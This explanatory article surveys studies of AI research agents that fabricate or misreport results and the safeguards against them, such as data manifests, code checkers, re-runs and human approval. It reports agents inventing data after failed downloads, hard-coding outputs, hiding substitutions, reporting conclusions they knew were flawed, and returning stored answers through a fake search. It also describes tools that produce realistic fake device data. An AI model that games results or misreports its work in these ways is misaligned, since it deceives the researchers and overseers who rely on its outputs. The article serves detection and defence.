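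The catalogue is more useful for showing how fabrication starts, often with an ordinary problem in getting data. In one session, an agent tried every route to a cloud archive of climate-model output and ended at a page that required payment. It then invented the fields it could not download, which a person discovered by reading the final response. After a download failed, agents in two of the systems put random numbers in variables named as if they held model output. In early development, the team also found that an agent had published made-up long-term climate averages with high confidence and credited them to real datasets.

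Substitutions were harder to see. An agent had selected ten climate models for a regional study, three of them because their fine grids could represent the region's mountains. When it fetched the data in a later session, it used standard versions of those three but still presented the result as "the ten selected models". It mentioned smaller changes in footnotes, but not this one. Suppose the seven other models project 2.0 °C of warming, the three detailed ones 3.0 °C and their standard versions 2.0 °C. The substitution would lower the average from 2.3 to 2.0 °C and remove the evidence about the mountains.

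In another session, an agent lost access to a detailed simulation, used a different one and correctly logged the swap. No one noticed that this had changed what the average meant until someone audited the log afterwards.

### Physics results that agents could not reproduce

Agents can also fabricate results when the data are available but the calculation fails. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers, all of which physicists at Peking University had already reproduced. Six combinations of model and agent software tried each task three times, with only the paper and the instructions.

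The best combination of agent and model, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall. It scored 78% for understanding the method and 92% for completing the task as instructed, but 21% for matching the data, which counted for 60% of the total. No combination scored above 90% on all four measures in any task.

In several tasks, the simulation crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly, and the agent invented the output. Instead of looking for the cause, it wrote the output files from a simple formula, fixed values or a curve fitted by hand. The files had the right format, so a check for missing files would have passed them.

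One task used the density matrix renormalisation group, a method for calculating how chains of interacting quantum particles behave. The agent's program had all the expected parts, but the stage that should have refined the result only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that made the figures drew exponential decay curves from constants written into the code instead of plotting the simulation's output. Some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

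Qiu and colleagues do not say how many runs contained fabricated data. The instructions had banned hard-coded output, and the researchers suggest that agents lose track of early instructions during long tasks. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Computing limits may have contributed. Each run had 2 to 8 GB of memory and at most six hours, and agents often ran out of memory by building full tables of numbers where compact ones would have worked.

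Other agents replaced the paper's method with an easier one. In a nuclear physics task, an agent was supposed to solve equations in which the particles and the field they move in depend on each other, but it used a fixed field. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but the energies of single particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, far more than the 0.5 MeV the task allowed. A reviewer who checked only the binding energies would have accepted the whole table.

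### How often agents invent results

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted failures by AI research agents. They turned published papers from seven fields into 100 research tasks that describe an open problem but not the method or the answer. Eight combinations of model and software ran each task once, for 800 runs in total. A separate AI agent then read the code, logs, data and report from every run and looked for 45 types of failure.

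The type called result hallucination covers made-up measurements, tables and charts. The judging agent found it in 3 of 100 runs for each of two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max. A related type, which covers invented citations and untraceable data, appeared in as few as 13 runs for GLM-5.2 and as many as 61 for GPT-5 mini.

The counts are approximate. On 50 runs that human experts had also examined, the judging agent found 81% of the failures the experts marked, and 85% of its findings were right. Fei and colleagues report these figures for all 45 types together, so the accuracy for invented results alone is unknown.

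The main example is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier trials. An agent running on MiniMax-M3 needed average weight gains from a trial whose tables were images. The tool that fetched the page returned a message that it could not read the numbers and would not make them up. The agent then reconstructed them in code, starting from an assumed gain of about 2,800 g in the control group. It combined these with some real values and reported an effect of −2.55 standard deviations at the highest dose, with a p-value of 0.047.

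The agent labelled the step a reconstruction but did not label the effect sizes or p-values, which readers would assume were based on measured data. The case therefore lies between a declared estimate and an invented result. This type of failure was flagged in more than a third of Qwen3.7-max runs, so Fei and colleagues' description of it as empirically rare fits the two Claude models but not Qwen3.7-max.

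Stronger models invented less evidence, but all eight combinations made unsupported claims at nearly the same rate. In 72% of runs, the code did not carry out the method described in the report. One report stated that removing half the connections in a small neural network cut its energy use to 596 picojoules, but the agent's own results file gave 1,191, the same as for the full network. Comparing the report with that file would have exposed the error, but the agent never did.

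In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. One agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's energy demand with a neural network that had barely learned anything. It wrote in its self-review that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable", but the agent's abstract still opened with the claim that the simple model was 22.4% better.

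### When invented data look like a real experiment

Agents are also starting to run laboratory instruments, and the raw data they report could be fake. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) used ChatGPT's data-analysis tool to produce data like those physicists publish about quantum devices. One set of four plots is consistent with a single superconducting qubit. The tool needed no archive of real measurements, because simple equations describe such devices well. Frolov and Kravchenko then asked it to add noise and sudden jumps.

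They also altered a real measurement from a tiny wire attached to a superconductor. The original data showed an unremarkable pattern. By changing a strip only a few pixels wide, the tool added a peak of the kind physicists look for as a sign of Majorana modes, long-sought states that could be useful for quantum computing. Most of the file remained genuine, so a program that looks for AI-made data would have little to detect.

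In a third test, they recorded the idle noise of a common laboratory amplifier and asked the tool for new noise with the same frequency spectrum. The spectra were identical, so the fake would pass a spectrum test. Two real recordings never have identical spectra, so an exact match is suspicious, but only someone with the original recording could notice it.

Frolov and Kravchenko judged the realism of the data themselves and did not test whether other experts could distinguish them from real data. They considered statistical tests, AI detectors, watermarks and blockchain records, and found all of these to be weaker safeguards than sharing large volumes of original data. An experiment can leave thousands of files with timestamps, temperatures and instrument settings that all have to agree. The chat tool failed to track its own changes over repeated edits and could not handle gigabytes of data.

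That obstacle may not last, because an agent can write one simulation program with a fixed set of device properties and use it to generate thousands of consistent files without remembering any of them. Sharing the full data still makes faking more work and gives other researchers more to check, but repeating the experiment is a stronger test, a point the paper also makes.

### Tools that fail openly

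The best evidence for restricting what an agent may do comes from hydrology. Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, compared two ways of using language models to analyse rivers and land water in a climate model. The language model either wrote its own Python script or chose from 24 expert-checked tools, which a separate program then ran. Six language models, from the small Phi-4 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried seven tasks four times each, for a total of 168 attempts per approach.

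The scripts succeeded in about 5% of first attempts and the tool-based workflows in more than 80% (Kuznetsov and colleagues cite 82%). The three strongest models succeeded every time with the tools.

The scoring probably makes the gap look larger than it is. An answer counted as correct only if its numbers were bit-for-bit identical to those from a hand-built reference workflow, so a script could use a sound method and still be marked wrong for a difference in the last decimal place. The test also included only tasks that the tools could handle, so it gives little evidence about questions that the toolmakers did not foresee.

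But some failures were clearly real. For one task, GPT-5 wrote a script that ignored how much of each coastal grid cell is land. Suppose a river basin has 49 inland cells and one coastal cell that is half sea, and runoff is 2.0 mm a day everywhere on land. A script that treats the coastal cell as all land, with no runoff from the sea half, gets a basin average of 1.98 mm a day. GPT-5's averages were similarly close, within 1 to 2% of the reference, and its figure looked professional.

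When Zhou and colleagues returned error messages to the models for up to three rounds so that they could fix their own crashes, the share of script runs with plausible but wrong results rose from about 16% to 40%. An error message helps a model repair a crash, but it doesn't show whether the method is right. With the tools, the share stayed low. The program checks each workflow before running it, and if a step fails, it skips every later step that depends on it, so the user sees a gap in the results.

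An agent with good tools can still request data for the wrong region or period. *TerraBench* (2026), a test of agents on Earth-science problems, found that agents were much better at using tools than at getting the final answer right. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that more than 84% of the numerical results in that test were outside the allowed tolerance.

### No silent fallbacks

A fallback is a value or method that a program uses when the intended one fails. In another of Zhou and colleagues' runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a script that could not cut out the shapes of most of the six river basins, so it gave five of them the same default values. Its output listed 1.73 mm of rain a day for both the Amazon and the Orange River in southern Africa, which anyone who knows the two rivers would reject. The error would have been much harder to see if the script had used a plausible regional average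 for each basin.

Agents therefore need a rule that a failed step must produce a visible failure. Kuznetsov and colleagues now ban synthetic fallbacks in their tools. A tool that cannot reach its source must return a low-confidence failure that names what is missing. They also accept "unknown" as an answer, so the agent can report that instead of inventing a number.

The tool also has to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. When a software update broke the literature search in one system, the system recorded each crash as an empty result, and the agent answered without any literature. In another case, a disaster database returned an empty table for a coastal city prone to storm surges because of gaps in its location data. Readers could have taken the empty table to mean that the city was safe.

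A ban built into an agent's tools does not cover code the agent writes itself, and PRBench shows that agents can ignore a ban in their instructions.

### Rules for substitutions and a list of what arrived

Some data substitutions are harmless. For example, climate centres often run the same model several times from slightly different starting points, and one run can usually replace another in an average. But using a different model, a coarser grid or another period changes the question being studied. A substitution policy should list the allowed replacements before the work starts and require the agent to stop and ask about anything else. The results table should name every replacement, including the allowed ones.

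The policy works best as a program that checks whether the delivered dataset has the same identifier as the requested one, because an agent may lose track of a written rule. The program will miss data that were replaced under the same identifier.

Each data delivery needs a manifest, a machine-readable list of what the agent requested, what arrived and what is missing. In one AI system for climate research, a request for all twelve months returned a stored file that covered only June to August. The label used to find stored files left out the months, so nothing the agent could read showed the difference. If the summer average at some place is 17 °C and the yearly average is 9 °C, a climate model that correctly gives 9 °C would look 8 °C too cold when compared with the summer data.

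The manifest has to be generated from the delivered file, for example by counting its time steps and reading its coordinates. In another incident, a tool fetched only part of the requested period but reported that it had fetched all of it. A manifest copied from the request would have contained the same error.

Reading the coordinates would also have exposed a fault that lasted about fourteen months. One system looked up western longitudes as negative numbers on a grid numbered from 0 to 360, so a request for 100° west, which is 260 on that grid, returned temperatures from the same latitude but near the Greenwich meridian. A manifest does not reveal errors in the values, such as a file whose stated unit is wrong.

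### Finding numbers that do not come from data

Before an agent's code runs, a program can search it for random-number generators that fill result variables and for long lists of typed-in results. Kuznetsov and colleagues' checker stops the run if it finds either, and its rule against random numbers has already caught real cases. The search needs exceptions because many sound methods use random numbers. It also misses invented results computed from a formula, such as the decay curves in PRBench.

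Auditors can also change the input and check whether the output changes to match. If every station reading goes up by 1 °C, the average must go up by 1 °C. An average of invented temperatures would not change.

The same test would expose two of Fei and colleagues' cases. In one, an agent was supposed to learn the solution of an equation from examples. It found the exact solution in the task description and submitted that without opening the examples, so deleting them would not have changed its answer. In the other, an agent had to search for the best arrangement of a quantum error-correcting code. Its program contained a real search that ran only if someone changed a hidden setting. By default, the program returned a stored answer, which would have stayed the same if the noise data had changed.

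This test shows only that the result depends on the data. GPT-5's coastal error would pass, since its averages rise and fall with the runoff. Checking the size of the results catches some errors of this kind, though no reasonable size check would catch a 1% error. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, an agent cited 10 to 100 picomolar as the normal zinc level in cells, but its own model started from 0.46 picomolar, so every increase it reported was 20 to 200 times too large.

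### Running the analysis again

A language model may write different code each time it is run, so a reviewer should re-run the original code with the same software and data versions. The new numbers should match the reported ones within a stated tolerance. This check catches reported results that the code never produced, including the 596 picojoules.

Re-running an agent's code repeats its bugs, and if the code only returns a stored answer, the re-run will reproduce that too. To find errors in the method, a second person or a different model has to write the analysis independently, ideally without seeing the first version. Reviewers can also test the results against observations withheld from the agent.

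Reviewers also need the logs from the run. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how well a language-model reviewer could detect planted flaws. Its accuracy was 55% when it had only the paper and 82% when it also had the logs and code. The test did not include human reviewers, but they would probably benefit from the logs and code too.

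The system that runs the code should write these logs, because an agent's own account may be wrong. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes models that silently misreport what they have run, and its benchmark requires them to run code that others can inspect.

Few developers of research agents publish such records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems, mostly for machine-learning research. Developers had released code for 20 of them, but random seeds or execution traces for only 9. Fewer may have released full traces, since seeds alone were enough to count. One person classified the systems from the full papers. A second person, who saw only abstracts, agreed on released materials for nine out of ten systems in a sample. Ding and colleagues did not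 check whether the released code runs.

### A person decides on release

Kuznetsov and colleagues let routine steps run automatically but require human approval for costly or legally significant actions and for the final release. The person who approves a result should see the manifest, the list of substitutions and the outcome of each check beside the result.

Reading an AI agent's report is not enough to check its data. For more than two years, one system sent latitude and longitude to a biodiversity database in the wrong order and received species from the wrong part of the planet. For a question about an inland garden, the species list included a deep-sea fish, which the language model explained as a sign that the sea was near. The system's answers repeatedly passed casual review.

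Random spot checks work poorly when fabrication is rare. If 3 of every 100 results contain invented numbers, a person who checks 20 at random has a 54% chance of finding none, and would need to check 99 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 36 of every 100 did, seven checks would be enough for the same 95% chance. For models that rarely fabricate, people should spend most of their time on results that the automatic checks flagged and on those that matter most.

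A panel of AI reviewers does not replace this person. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive agent lowered a group's accuracy and increased its agreement on wrong answers. AI reviewers are more useful if they re-run the code and report what failed.

The person also needs the power to hold a result back. Fei and colleagues suggest that software could block a report when the agent's own review finds the result uninterpretable, until the agent changes the result or the claim. They have not tested this, and an agent might learn to write milder reviews. A human who reads the logs can still find a flaw the agent left out of its review.
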